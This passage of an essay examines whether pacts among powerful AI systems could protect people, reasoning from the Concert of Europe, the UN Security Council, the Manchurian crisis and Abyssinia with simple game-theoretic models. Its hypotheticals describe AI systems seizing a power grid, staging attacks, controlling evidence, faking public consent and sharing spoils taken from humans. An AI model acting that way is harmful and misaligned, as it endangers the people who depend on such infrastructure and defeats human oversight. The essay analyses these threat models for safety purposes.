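But the middle range that Andreatta describes might not exist for AI systems, which can feel safe while people are in danger. In calm times they would be able to help but uninterested, and a crisis that threatened only people would not change that. A pact therefore needs members that either care about people or have the fear of being next that Hanson describes, and that are together strong enough to stop the violator.

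AI systems might come to trust a collective security pact more easily than states do, if they can inspect one another. In Andreatta's account, states won't rely on collective security until it has worked, but it won't work until they rely on it. An AI system that could verify that another member was built to enforce the pact's rule would not have to wait for a first success before relying on the pact. Humans might not be able to check the same evidence, so the AI members could trust the pact long before the people it protects had good reason to.

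### Whether the conditions ask too much

No group of states has met every condition, and probably no group of AI systems would. George Downs and Keisuke Iida argue that this proves less than critics think. In a passage that Andreatta quotes, they write that different kinds of collective security system will produce "different amounts of security". Mearsheimer cites them among the scholars who think a pact can do without some states if its members still have overwhelming force. *Collective Security beyond the Cold War*, which contains their chapter, also says that whatever limits collective security limits alliances and other joint action, and alliances are still considered possible even though allies can be unreliable.

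The preponderance formula supports them up to a point. If a violator has a tenth of all strength, others holding five-sixths of the remaining strength can be absent, indifferent or busy. The others need not all be trustworthy or share the same views. The strict conditions matter more as the violator gets stronger, and the pact needs everyone only at the limit. An imperfect pact could therefore protect people from most individual systems, but not from the strongest, which could do the most harm.

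Andreatta accepts that collective security is useful in some cases but warns that a partial system can do damage. Collective security might discourage states from forming alliances or acting early against a growing threat, and automatic duties could exhaust them in minor wars before a major one. He therefore disputes a claim from the 1990s that, at its worst, collective security is "roughly equivalent to balancing under anarchy at its best", which would mean states could try it at no risk.

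The danger for humans is that they might give up other protections in exchange for a pact. Suppose people gave each AI system more independence because the nine others had promised to restrain it if it misbehaved. That promise might hold against J, C and even B, but not against A a few months later. People would lose little by adding such a pact to their existing protections, but much more if it led them to give up off-switches or limits on computing power, which may be the only measures that keep A weak enough for the pact to work.

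## Everyone or only the strongest: universal pacts and concerts

The five weakest systems might not need to belong to the pact, since A, C, D and E could stop B without them. A concert, unlike a universal pact, includes only a few of the strongest powers, which manage order by consulting each other and don't promise to act. The best-known example, the Concert of Europe, began in 1815 and had broken down by the time of the Crimean War (1853–56). It served its members much better than the League of Nations later served its own.

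### How the Concert of Europe worked

Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia founded the Concert of Europe after defeating Napoleon, and admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) identifies four main rules. The great powers gave themselves a special status above other states. They agreed to change Europe's borders only together, and to hold periodic meetings about disputes. They also agreed to favour conservative governments over revolutionary ones, though the treaties were vague about this and the members soon quarrelled over it.

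The treaty of November 1815 provided for the meetings but did not specify what members had to do after them. *The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) quotes a British memorandum explaining that any enforcement measures "have been deliberately left to arise out of the circumstances of the time". The League's Article 16 required immediate sanctions, but members of the Concert only had to come and talk, and Britain often refused to do even that. Lascurettes counts 26 meetings. Rulers or foreign ministers attended fewer than ten, and ambassadors handled the rest.

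Jervis argues in *From Balance to Concert* that talking did restrain the powers. A government that had promised to discuss every major change could not easily surprise the others with one. The powers often negotiated jointly with outsiders such as Turkey, so each could see that the others weren't making private deals. They also renounced gains in advance. When Britain, France and Russia agreed to force Turkey to free Greece, they promised not to seek territory, exclusive influence or any commercial advantage unavailable to other nations.

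Jervis explains this restraint with the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AI. Suppose a player gets *T* for exploiting the other, *R* if both cooperate and *P* if neither does. In the standard repeated version, where one betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperating pays if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*),

where *δ* measures patience, as before. With invented payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, *δ* must be at least one half. A long war against a state that tried to dominate everyone changes the payoffs. *P* falls, because the victors know that a quarrel could let the old enemy return. *T* falls too, because the other victors will probably side with whichever of them is cheated. If *T* drops to 4 and *P* to 0, *δ* need only be a quarter. A group of two cannot offer the victim this kind of support, so Jervis thinks a concert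 works better with more than two members.

Slantchev (2005) argues in *Territory and Commitment* that when the Congress of Vienna redrew the map of Europe in 1814–15, the powers also divided the gains roughly in proportion to their military strength. Larger monarchies absorbed the old republics of Genoa and Venice. Later, the powers let each other take the lead in particular regions, such as Austria in northern Italy and Britain in the Low Countries. Lascurettes notes that the size of these spheres of influence roughly matched each power's military strength.

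### Who gained and who paid

No two great powers fought each other between 1815 and 1853. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, compares battlefield deaths in European wars from 1715 to 1792 (about 1,858,000) with those from 1815 to 1914 (about 635,000). Allowing for population growth and the different lengths of the periods, he puts the earlier death rate at seven to eight times the later one. The comparison leaves out the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, and Schroeder warns that the figures are rough. But he lists disputes that the powers settled by diplomacy, including the one over Belgian independence, and finds nothing comparable in the eighteenth century.

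Small states also benefited. Schroeder thinks they had never been so safe from conquest by a great power, and Lascurettes reports that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859. The great powers wanted small states as buffers between them. Switzerland, for example, was neutral, but its neighbours could all interfere in its affairs as long as none of them controlled it alone. Poland did not benefit. Russia, Prussia and Austria had already divided it among themselves, and in 1815 they divided it again.

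People in small states were less safe than the states themselves. In 1820, revolutionaries in Naples forced their king to accept a constitution. Austria, Russia and Prussia declared that they could use force against any state whose revolution threatened others. The British foreign secretary, Castlereagh, objected to making this a general rule, but agreed to let Austria intervene in Naples as long as it did not use the intervention to expand. Austrian troops restored the king's absolute power in 1821, and French troops did the same for the king of Spain in 1823.

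Schroeder counts the suppression of both revolutions among the period's diplomatic successes, because the powers managed it without a serious quarrel. Castlereagh's condition protected Austria's rivals but not the Neapolitans. Naples was represented at the congress that approved the invasion only by its king, whom the powers had invited.

The concert also harmed people outside Europe. Schroeder argues that the powers kept the peace partly by separating European politics from their rivalry overseas. For most of the century, Britain enlarged its own empire without seriously hindering French and Dutch expansion overseas.

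### Whether the Concert kept the peace

Historians disagree about how much of this peace the Concert produced. W. N. Medlicott wrote that "it was peace that maintained the Concert", meaning that governments cooperated because they were already determined to avoid war. Jervis partly agrees, but notes that states can all want security and still fight, so wanting peace doesn't explain how they achieved it. He also expects this wish for peace to fade. He finds only three concerts in modern history, each after a war against a state that tried to dominate the others, and the two that followed the world wars lasted about a year each.

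Schroeder doubts that the mood of 1815 explains the peace, since earlier wars had also left Europe exhausted. His best evidence is that the revolutions of 1848–50 destroyed much of the conservative solidarity of 1815, yet when they ended, no great powers had gone to war with each other and no international border had moved. Even in the Crimean War, only Sardinia-Piedmont joined Britain and France, though they tried hard to draw in the neutral powers.

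Slantchev argues that the Vienna settlement lasted because the states strong enough to overturn it were satisfied with their shares, and the dissatisfied ones faced others with both the strength and a selfish reason to stop them. This explanation does not depend on goodwill or on meetings. Schroeder's evidence from 1848 does not count against it, because the map was still the same. Lascurettes replies to sceptics like Slantchev that leaders spoke and acted quite differently from how purely self-interested leaders would have. Russia, for instance, repeatedly refrained from taking advantage of the declining Ottoman Empire when its partners asked for restraint.

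If Slantchev is right, a lasting settlement gives each party a share that matches its strength. That would be bad for humans, who own far more than they could defend against powerful AI systems. A concert of such systems could keep the peace among its members by taking resources from people until each party's share matched its strength.

### Proposals for a new concert

Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a global concert in 2021, with China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States as members. Together they account for about 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. They would meet in private, without votes, vetoes or binding commitments, and each could still act alone when it thought its vital interests were at stake. Four regional organizations, including the African Union, would send delegations but not be members. In *A Concert of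 Powers for a Global Era*, a shorter version of the proposal published by Project Syndicate, Haass and Kupchan admit that the concert would sacrifice representation for efficacy.

They also assume that no member is bent on conquest. If one became a persistent aggressor, the others would expel it and unite against it. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than a year after their proposal. Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) cites that war as evidence against the idea of a concert, which relies on great powers to restrain themselves and would probably give them a free hand near their own borders. It also argues that a new meeting place probably wouldn't make rivals agree, and that an aggrieved power could probably still block decisions without a formal veto. Kupchan still favours the approach, and in a 2026 interview, Georgetown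 SFS's *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he proposed several concerts to coordinate a more regional world.

### A concert of AI systems

A concert of A to E would have advantages over a pact of all ten. Five members would have only 10 pairs that need to monitor each other, compared with 45 for ten members. Five can also agree faster, which matters if a violator is growing quickly, and the others would notice if one of them did nothing. Together they would have 80 per cent of the total strength, so they could easily stop any system outside the group.

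But a concert has no fixed rule about what its members must do when one of them harms people. Suppose only A, B and C formed one, and B then seized the power grid. A and C might object that B was getting stronger and demand a share of the electricity. If the grid were worth 6.2 units of strength, B could give 3 to A and 1.2 to C and keep 2. Each would then be a tenth stronger, so the balance among them would be unchanged and their dispute settled. People in the region would still have no running water. A pact to protect people would rule out this deal, because A and C would have to stop B whatever it offered them.

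The members could copy the European powers and promise not to profit from a violation or from punishing it. They would then have to return the grid to its human operators. This would remove the reason to share the proceeds, but the members could release each other from the promise whenever they would all gain. Britain, France and Russia made their promise about Greece mainly to monitor each other.

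People could attend the meetings, but that might not help them. The systems would choose whom to invite, and they might choose a government that wanted their help against its own citizens, as the king of Naples did. Membership would be harder to get, since Haass and Kupchan would admit members for their power and influence, which people asking for protection would already have lost.

People might be safer as a buffer between AI systems. If A and B each feared that the other would control the grid, both might prefer to leave it to human operators. Even if neither cared about people, both would then have a selfish reason to protect something people need. But they would have less reason to do so if they could inspect each other or build a system they both trusted to run the grid. They would also need to protect only the operators, and might tell those operators whom to supply.

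On Jervis's account, AI systems would form a concert only after fighting a war against one that tried to dominate them all, and people might suffer a great deal in that war. Jervis also thinks concerts decay when a generation that never saw the war takes over. Developers replace AI systems within months, so a concert among them might decay quickly unless the new systems learned caution from their predecessors' records.

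### The Security Council and its veto

The United Nations combines a universal pact with a concert of great powers. Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to police the world together. The American Interest's *A World Reimagined* (2014) describes this plan as a global version of the Concert of Europe. In the final arrangement, every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Security Council decides on enforcement. The Council's resolutions can bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the great powers gave their consent in return for the veto, which guarantees that the Council will never act against what they consider their vital interests.

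Unlike a concert alone, such a hybrid would require weaker AI systems to carry out sanctions the council ordered, and would give them a forum for complaints if the council did nothing. The invasion of Ukraine shows the limits of such a forum when the violator is a permanent member. Russia used its veto to block UN sanctions against itself. The General Assembly condemned the invasion and suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, but it could not order anyone to act, so other states decided for themselves whether to punish Russia or help Ukraine.

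Suppose A to E were permanent members of an AI council and each had a veto. The council could act against F to J, but not against any of the five strongest systems. B could seize the grid and veto any response, although A alone is strong enough to stop it. Even E, with a strength of only 8, could block any council action against it.

One remedy is to ignore the violator's vote. The League partly did this. When its Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, it needed unanimity only among members that were not parties to the dispute. Under such a rule, B could no longer block action by itself, though it could still offer C some of the electricity in return for a veto. Abolishing the veto would solve that problem, but A might then refuse to join.

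Whether the others need A depends on how much each would contribute. If stopping B takes a strength of 30, as before, C to J could do it without A, because they have 50 between them. If they contributed only half their strength, that would provide 25, so they would need A's help, and A could demand a veto in return.

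## Agreeing that a violation has happened: Manchuria

Members of a pact can punish a violator together only once they agree that a violation has happened. Agreement was easy in the power-grid example because B locked out the operators and the taps ran dry. A cleverer violator would dispute the facts or offer an excuse. Japan did both after its army began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931. The League of Nations, to which both Japan and China belonged, took seventeen months to reach a verdict.

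### The seizure of Manchuria

Japan owned a railway in southern Manchuria, and its Kwantung Army guarded the line under a lease. The historian Miklós Lojkó recounts in *Railways and Diplomats* how officers of the army blew up a piece of Japan's own track near Mukden on the night of 18 September 1931. The damage was so slight that an express train got through soon afterwards. The army blamed Chinese soldiers and began shelling their barracks within the hour. The Chinese garrison had orders to avoid any clash with Japan and did not resist. Within five months, the Kwantung Army held most of Manchuria's major cities.

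China appealed to the League on 21 September under Article 11, which made any threat of war the concern of all members. Council decisions under that article had to be unanimous, and Japan's vote counted, so the Council could do only what Japan accepted. On 30 September the Council noted Japan's promise to withdraw its troops to the railway zone once Japanese lives and property were safe. On 8 October the Japanese army bombed the city of Chinchow, far from the site of the explosion.

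China also asked for a neutral commission to visit Manchuria. The Japanese delegate stalled, and the United States at first opposed the idea. According to a chronology on ibiblio, the Japanese ambassador had convinced Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, that outside pressure would weaken the civilians in Japan's cabinet. The Council did not create the commission until 10 December. Its five members came from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States, and Lord Lytton, a British peer, chaired it.

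The Lytton Commission travelled by ship and reached Tokyo on 29 February 1932. It then visited Shanghai, Nanking and Beijing before entering Manchuria on 20 April, seven months after the explosion. By then Japan had turned the territory into a nominally independent state, Manchukuo, with China's last emperor as its head. Lytton (1932), in *Manchuria*, called his instructions "rather ironical". The League had asked him to report on anything that threatened to disturb the peace between China and Japan, and he arrived to find Manchuria occupied and a battle under way in Shanghai.

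The League distributed the Commission's report on 1 October 1932. According to Lojkó, the Commission accepted the Chinese account of the night of 18 September and added that the Japanese operations could not count as legitimate self-defence even if Chinese soldiers had caused the explosion. Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute*, a press summary of the time, reports that the Commission did not rule out that the officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves. The Commission also concluded that Manchukuo had not grown out of a genuine independence movement.

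But the Commission also stressed Japan's large economic interests in Manchuria and advised against simply restoring the situation of early September 1931. It proposed an autonomous Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with Japanese among its foreign advisers. Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* criticized the report for repeatedly mentioning Japan's treaty rights without settling what they were. Accounts still differ on how the report assigned blame. Lojkó thinks it put most of the blame on Japan, while the Office of the Historian's *The Mukden Incident of 1931 and the Stimson Doctrine* describes it as blaming both sides equally.

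China had meanwhile moved its case to Article 15, under which the votes of the disputing parties did not count. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a statement based on the Lytton Report by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining, and the chairman declared the vote unanimous. The Japanese delegates walked out. Japan gave notice in March that it was leaving the League, and its army overran another Chinese province, Jehol.

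### Non-recognition instead of sanctions

Japan's main penalty was non-recognition, which means that other governments treat a conquest as legally void and neither exchange ambassadors nor sign treaties with the new state. The United States announced on 7 January 1932, in a note that ibiblio summarizes, that it would not recognize any situation, treaty or agreement brought about in breach of the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war. This policy became known as the Stimson doctrine, and the League's Assembly adopted the same principle that March. It required almost no sacrifice from other governments, and Japan kept Manchuria until the Soviet army took it at the end of the Second World War.

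The economic sanctions in Article 16 of the Covenant would have cost far more, but they applied only if a member had "resorted to war." Japan had not declared war, and although the Assembly found that Japanese troops had seized a large part of China by force, it did not rule that Japan had resorted to war. Costa (2011), in *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security*, cites the historian F. S. Northedge's explanation that the Covenant's drafters had the First World War in mind and had prepared for openly declared wars, not sudden, camouflaged attacks.

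Members could have read Article 16 more broadly, but they did not want to because Japan was strong and far away. The United States was not a member and could have kept trading with Japan, which would have made an embargo largely useless. The Soviet Union, Manchuria's neighbour, was also outside the League and refused to join the committee the Assembly set up to follow the dispute.

The Depression made everyone less willing to give up trade. Britain had to abandon the gold standard within days of the explosion, and the Office of the Historian reports little American support for sanctions. History Is Now Magazine's *The US Response to Aggression Against China in the 1930s* reports that some members of the American Cabinet also thought an empty threat was worse than useless. Britain also risked losing colonies and trading settlements in Asia. Its ambassador in Tokyo, Francis Lindley, warned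 London that open antagonism with Japan would endanger the Empire.

*After the Enquiry* lists Sweden, Ireland, Switzerland, Czechoslovakia and Spain among the smaller members that wanted a quick decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to talk Japan into concessions. In the ten-system example, F to J would demand action against B while A and C would prefer to negotiate. Even Lytton opposed sanctions, because he expected the Japanese public to turn against the militarists if other countries left Japan alone to reflect on its disgrace.

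### How much the missing facts mattered

The League would probably not have imposed sanctions even if it had learned the truth the morning after the explosion. By February 1933 nearly every member agreed on what had happened, and they still did little. The most important facts had been public long before then. Anyone could see in October 1931 that bombing a distant city was not a way to guard a railway, whoever had damaged the track. In 1935 the League quickly condemned Italy's invasion of Abyssinia, but its sanctions did not stop the invasion. Costa likewise thinks that the Covenant's loose wording allowed a weak response, but that conflicting national interests were the main cause.

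The slow inquiry still did harm. In September 1931 Japan's government was promising to withdraw, and other states could have pressed it to keep its word. A year later they would have had to drive out an army and dismantle a state that Japan had just recognized. Governments that did not want to act could also use the inquiry as a respectable reason to wait.

Lojkó offers another explanation, arguing that Britain and France were not convinced that Japan was in the wrong because Western powers had long used force to win railways and trading rights in China. Miles Lampson, the British minister there, wrote that foreign powers had previously "had occasion to chastise the Chinese" and had then resumed friendly relations. A diplomat who thought this way could accept all the findings of the Lytton Report and still regard Japan's conduct as normal.

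Members of an AI pact could disagree in the same way, however good the evidence. C might accept that B had seized the grid but see nothing wrong with it, particularly if C had done something similar elsewhere.

### Knowing what the others will do

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Suppose a ruler wants to rob one group of citizens. The ruler loses power if all groups resist, but if only the victims resist, they fail and end up worse off than if they hadn't tried. The ruler can therefore rob one group at a time as long as the others don't resist, and will respect everyone's rights only if robbing any group would lead all of them to resist together.

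An invented example shows when a group that has lost nothing would join in. Resisting costs each group 1, and a robbery costs its victim 3. If the other groups think only about today, they stay out. But suppose they expect that staying out would end all mutual defence, so that the ruler would rob every group in every later period. If *p* is the chance that all the others needed will resist too, a group should resist when

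*p* × 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1,

where *δ* measures patience, as before. With *δ* at one half, *p* must be at least a third.

Now suppose that A stays out of a confrontation with B, so that C, D and E must all act to stop B. C is certain that B has broken the pact, but thinks D and E are each only 50 per cent likely to agree. If their judgements are independent, the chance that both join is 25 per cent, and C stays out. If C thought each of them 80 per cent likely to agree, the chance would be 64 per cent, and C would act. D and E have to make the same guess about C. All three could therefore see the violation and do nothing, because each doubts that the others saw it.

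A clear public rule and a public verdict both make this guess easier. Every government learned from the Assembly's vote what the others thought of Japan's conduct. But *p* also depends on whether the others are willing to act, and by 1933 every government could see that they were not. A verdict helps only when members would act if they knew that others agreed.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) presents a later model of what such a rule has to look like. Two buyers deal with a seller who sometimes cheats, and a boycott deters the seller only if both buyers join it. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, and they cannot talk to each other. They therefore need a public source that classifies the seller's actions, and each must know that the other uses it too. Its classifications must be clear, stable and predictable. Each buyer must also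 agree with them often enough to find boycotts worthwhile, including those over wrongs done to the other buyer.

Hadfield and Weingast point out that such a system can tolerate very little ambiguity. Each buyer has to predict both how the source will classify an action and what the other buyer and the seller will predict. A rule that most members of an AI pact found fairly clear might therefore still be too vague for them to act together.

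### Violations that are hard to recognize

An AI system could violate a pact gradually. Suppose B starts with 5 per cent of a region's electricity and takes two percentage points more each month. C would object at 20 per cent, D at 30 and E at 40. If it takes all three to stop B, they won't act until B passes 40 per cent in the eighteenth month, because joint action has to wait for the most tolerant member it needs. If the pact had set the limit at 20 per cent, and all three expected each other to enforce it, they could have acted in the eighth month.

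B could also stage a cyberattack on the grid, blame human hackers and take control to "restore order", then deny that it had violated the pact. Investigators might then depend on records that B kept. The Lytton Commission faced similar obstacles. Japanese minders followed it everywhere in Manchuria, and Lytton later complained that his hosts had treated the Commission as prisoners in Mukden. Other AI systems could check B's story more easily if they kept their own records of the grid from the start.

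B might also act through people, by bribing or persuading the grid's managers to give all the orders themselves. Manchukuo worked much like this, with Chinese officials in prominent posts and Japanese advisers making the important decisions. The Commission asked who held power, and found that the new state depended on Japanese troops. Investigators of the grid could ask whether the managers were able to refuse B's instructions and keep their jobs.

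A violation would be hardest to recognize if people appeared to consent to it. B could make the power supply unreliable and then offer to fix it if the regional government handed over the grid. A vote in favour would look like a free choice. In Manchuria, crowds waved flags for Manchukuo in a propaganda film about the Commission's visit, but the Commission also received 1,550 letters in Chinese and 400 in Russian, many of them complaints. *After the Enquiry* notes that people sent them despite great fear. An AI system might intercept such letters or write thousands in support of itself.

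Some consent would be genuine, because people may well prefer to let an AI system run the grid if it does so better than they can. A pact that forbade every handover would overrule the people it was supposed to protect. A more sensible test is whether people had a working alternative when they agreed and could take the grid back if they changed their minds.

### Acting before the facts are certain

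The League took more than a year to produce the Lytton Report. At the growth rates in the earlier example, B would outgrow the pact in less time, and people without running water cannot wait even a week. AI systems might investigate much faster than five commissioners travelling by ship, but B could also act faster than the Kwantung Army.

Members might therefore have to act on incomplete evidence. Let *p* now be the probability that B has committed a violation, *H* the harm if the others wrongly do nothing and *W* the harm if they wrongly act. They should act when

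*p* > *W*/(*H* + *W*).

Suppose *H* is 100. If shutting B down by mistake would do harm of 50, the others need to be more than a third sure. If they only returned the grid to its human operators while they investigated, a mistake might do harm of 5, and they would need to be only about 5 per cent sure. A pact could therefore demand strong evidence for shutting a system down but only reasonable suspicion for returning control to people. The Council tried something similar when it asked Japanese troops to return to the railway zone, but it relied on Japan to comply.

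### What counts as harm to humanity

Some cases would remain in dispute even if everyone knew exactly what B did. B might divert a hospital's electricity to medical research that it expected to save far more people than the power cut would kill. It might put millions of people out of work by doing their jobs better, or refuse to share a vaccine it had invented. It might help an elected government defeat a rebellion, or run the grid so well for so long that people forgot how to operate it. People disagree about which of these would be wrong, and AI systems trained by different companies in different countries would probably disagree too.

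If the pact protected "humanity" as a whole, it might permit B to sacrifice one region to benefit the rest. But if it protected every person from every harm, members would have grounds to act against each other almost daily, since nearly anything a powerful system does will hurt somebody.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a rule survives only if everyone whose help is needed to enforce it finds it worth enforcing. The members of an AI pact might therefore keep only the clauses that all the necessary enforcers cared about. Hadfield and Weingast also note that the rule has to protect only those who are essential to enforcement. The two buyers in their model are essential, but humans would not be essential in an AI pact. The model therefore gives no reason to expect AI systems to settle on a definition of harm that people would accept, so people would have to write one while they still had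 the leverage to insist on it.

### Bright lines and broad rules

A bright-line trigger names a specific act that anyone can check, such as locking human operators out of a power grid for more than ten minutes. A broad trigger forbids a whole kind of conduct, such as "harming humanity". It covers harms nobody foresaw, but each member has to interpret it. A member that wanted to avoid a conflict could decide B's conduct didn't qualify, while one that wanted to weaken a rival could call almost anything the rival did harmful.

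Bright lines are easier to coordinate on but also easier to evade. Japan, for example, conquered Manchuria without declaring war. B could similarly lock the operators out for nine minutes at a time, or leave them at their desks and ignore their commands. A bright line would also catch some harmless acts, such as B taking over the grid for an hour to prevent a collapse and then giving it back.

No list of violations can cover every case, so Hadfield and Weingast think a legal order needs someone with recognized authority to resolve unclear ones. One of their examples is the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. An AI pact could list a few clear violations that trigger an immediate, limited response, such as restoring human control, and include a broad clause that triggers only an investigation. A judge whose verdict binds every member would then decide on any more severe response.

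The party that judges violations should not also bear the burden of enforcement. The Assembly could reach a verdict without Japan's agreement, but not without that of Britain and France, which sat on the Council. Governments that did not want to impose sanctions had good reason to avoid a verdict that called for them. AI members would have the same temptation if they judged each other. Human judges would not have this conflict of interest, though B might find them easier to deceive, bribe or threaten.

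People could at least check some bright lines for themselves. The grid's operators would know that their controls had stopped working without having to understand B's goals or trust another AI system's account of them. They would also know before the hospitals ran out of fuel, so a ban on removing human control would give earlier warning than a ban on causing deaths. But it would forbid some useful automation, including any system that had to run the grid too quickly for a person to intervene.

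## Who pays to enforce: free-riding and Abyssinia

Once the members agree that B has broken the pact, some of them still have to stop it, which takes resources. All nine may sincerely want B stopped while each hopes the others will do the work. The League of Nations faced this problem in October 1935, when Italy invaded Ethiopia, then also called Abyssinia. This time the League did not have to wait for a commission to identify the aggressor. It named Italy within about a week and imposed sanctions, but Italy still conquered the country in seven months.

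### When a member gains by enforcing

Let *b* be what stopping the violator is worth to one member, and *c* what it costs that member to take part. If its help raises the chance of success by *Δ*, the member comes out ahead only when

*Δ* × *b* > *c*.

A member may stay out even if it badly wants B stopped, because its own help would probably not change the result. In the power-grid example, stopping B takes a combined strength of 30. Suppose each member thinks every other member is as likely to join as not. A, with a strength of 30, would then decide the result about 66 per cent of the time. J, with a strength of 2, would decide it only about 3 per cent of the time, because its help matters only if the others fall short by exactly 1 or 2. If stopping B is worth 10 to each of them, joining is worthwhile for A if it loses less than 6.6 by doing so, but for J only if it loses less than 0.3.

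Unless a member cares about the people without water, its *b* also leaves out whatever stopping B is worth to them.

### When one enforcer is enough

A weak violator should be easier to deal with. If J broke the pact, any one of the other nine could stop it alone. But *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) showed that groups can fail even at tasks that need only one volunteer. A member should act if no other member will, since *b* is greater than *c*. If another member will act, it should hold back and avoid *c*. The members may have no way of agreeing which of them should act.

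Let *q* be the chance that any given member stays out. A member that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A member that stays out gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others stay out too, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. In the equilibrium where all members behave alike, these two amounts are equal, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that nobody acts is therefore

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

If acting costs a fifth of what it is worth, the results are as follows.

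| Members able to act | Chance that a given member acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Adding potential enforcers makes it *less* likely that anyone enforces, though the chance that nobody does never rises above *c*/*b*, where *c* is what a member loses by acting and *b* is what each member gains if anyone acts. If *c* is half of *b*, a group of ten fails to enforce 46 per cent of the time. The chance to free-ride doesn't raise a member's average payoff, which is *b* − *c*, the same as it would get by always acting.

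A drawback of preponderance is therefore that the more easily the members can stop a violator, the more easily each can leave the job to somebody else. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) finds that larger groups are still more likely to do nothing when only one of the volunteers has to do the work, so wasted effort is only part of the problem.

A pact may avoid free-riding if enforcement costs some members less than others. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had 252 students play a game in which one player could steal 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay to punish the thief and recover everyone's money. When punishing cost every victim 25 units, they punished thieves less often in the larger groups, as the theory predicts. In other groups, punishing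 cost one victim 25 and the rest 35. These groups tended to leave punishment to the victim with the lower cost, without being told to. After some practice, that player punished about as often when there were five victims as when there were two.

Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) estimated in *Let Me, or Let George?* that between 15 and 36 per cent of their subjects would rather do a good deed themselves than have someone else do it. The share fell when helping cost four dollars instead of one. They concluded that such people can solve the free-riding problem unless a task needs widespread participation. One eager system could therefore deal with J, but stopping B would take A or several weaker systems together.

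### Why the strongest pay most

System A is the natural volunteer in the ten-system example. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) expect the same of states, with larger members of an alliance paying more than their proportional share. They also expect the alliance as a whole to spend too little, because each member stops spending when the next unit costs more than it is worth *to that member*. If a measure costs 5 and is worth 1 to each of nine members, nobody will pay for it alone, although it is worth 9 to them together.

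The lecture notes *International Alliances* give figures for NATO in 1964 that fit the prediction fairly well. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, while Belgium spent 3.7 per cent and Denmark 3.3. But Turkey, one of the poorer members, spent 5.8 per cent, slightly more than Germany.

Large members may also benefit from their spending. Critics whose objections E-International Relations summarizes point out that heavy spending can secure a country's leading position, support its arms industry and give it forces to use for its own purposes. A might likewise accept the burden of policing the other systems because it wanted to dominate them. That would solve the free-riding problem but make people dependent on A.

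### Punishing those who don't punish

A member that never harms humans can still weaken the pact by refusing to help punish members that do. This is called second-order free-riding, and it is probably common among people. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) report a survey experiment with 2,010 people in Britain and the United States, in which the most common strategy was never to punish anyone.

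The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the problem in 1986. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model, in which 20 agents repeatedly decide whether to break a rule. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. An agent that sees the offence can take 9 points from the offender by giving up 2 of its own. Successful agents leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Agents that punish lose points to provide a benefit that everyone shares, so they tend to leave fewer copies than agents that don't, and the rule eventually collapses.

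Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who saw an offence and did nothing. As before, the punished agent loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. An agent now saves points by punishing an offender whenever the chance of being penalised for doing nothing is above 2 in 9. But agents also lose points by punishing these shirkers, and the model has no further penalty for failing to do it. Axelrod instead assumed that agents who punish offenders are equally willing to punish shirkers, though real members could easily do one without the other.

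Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent offences if the agents started in a favourable state. Galan and Izquierdo used far more computing power to run the simulation for much longer. With Axelrod's numbers, the metanorm failed to prevent offences most of the time, and the starting state made no difference in the long run. Small changes to the model also changed the result, so these results don't show that metanorms always fail, but a pact can't simply add a clause against shirking and assume that members will enforce it.

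### The invasion of Abyssinia

By late 1934 Mussolini was seriously planning action against Ethiopia, and he had some reason to think the League's leading members would not resist. *An Infinite Scorn* (Farrell 2025) describes how a British government committee concluded in June 1935 that Britain had no vital interests in Ethiopia that would make it essential to oppose an Italian conquest. Italian intelligence obtained a copy of the committee's report, so Mussolini knew that *b* was small for Britain.

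British voters cared more than the committee did. Eleven million people had voted in the Peace Ballot, an unofficial referendum, and overwhelmingly supported the League and economic sanctions against aggressors. With an election approaching, the Foreign Secretary, Samuel Hoare, promised in September that Britain would fulfil its obligations under the Covenant, but he added a condition: "If the burden is to be borne it is to be borne collectively."

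Italy invaded on 3 October. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* describes the League's response, which took effect on 18 November. Nearly all members stopped buying Italian goods, lending Italy money, and selling it arms and certain other materials useful in war. But the export ban did not cover oil, coal, steel or pig iron. The League discussed adding them on 2 November, postponed the decision and dropped the proposal in January. The Suez Canal also stayed open to Italian ships, although British naval planners thought that closing it and blockading Italy would force Italy to submit.

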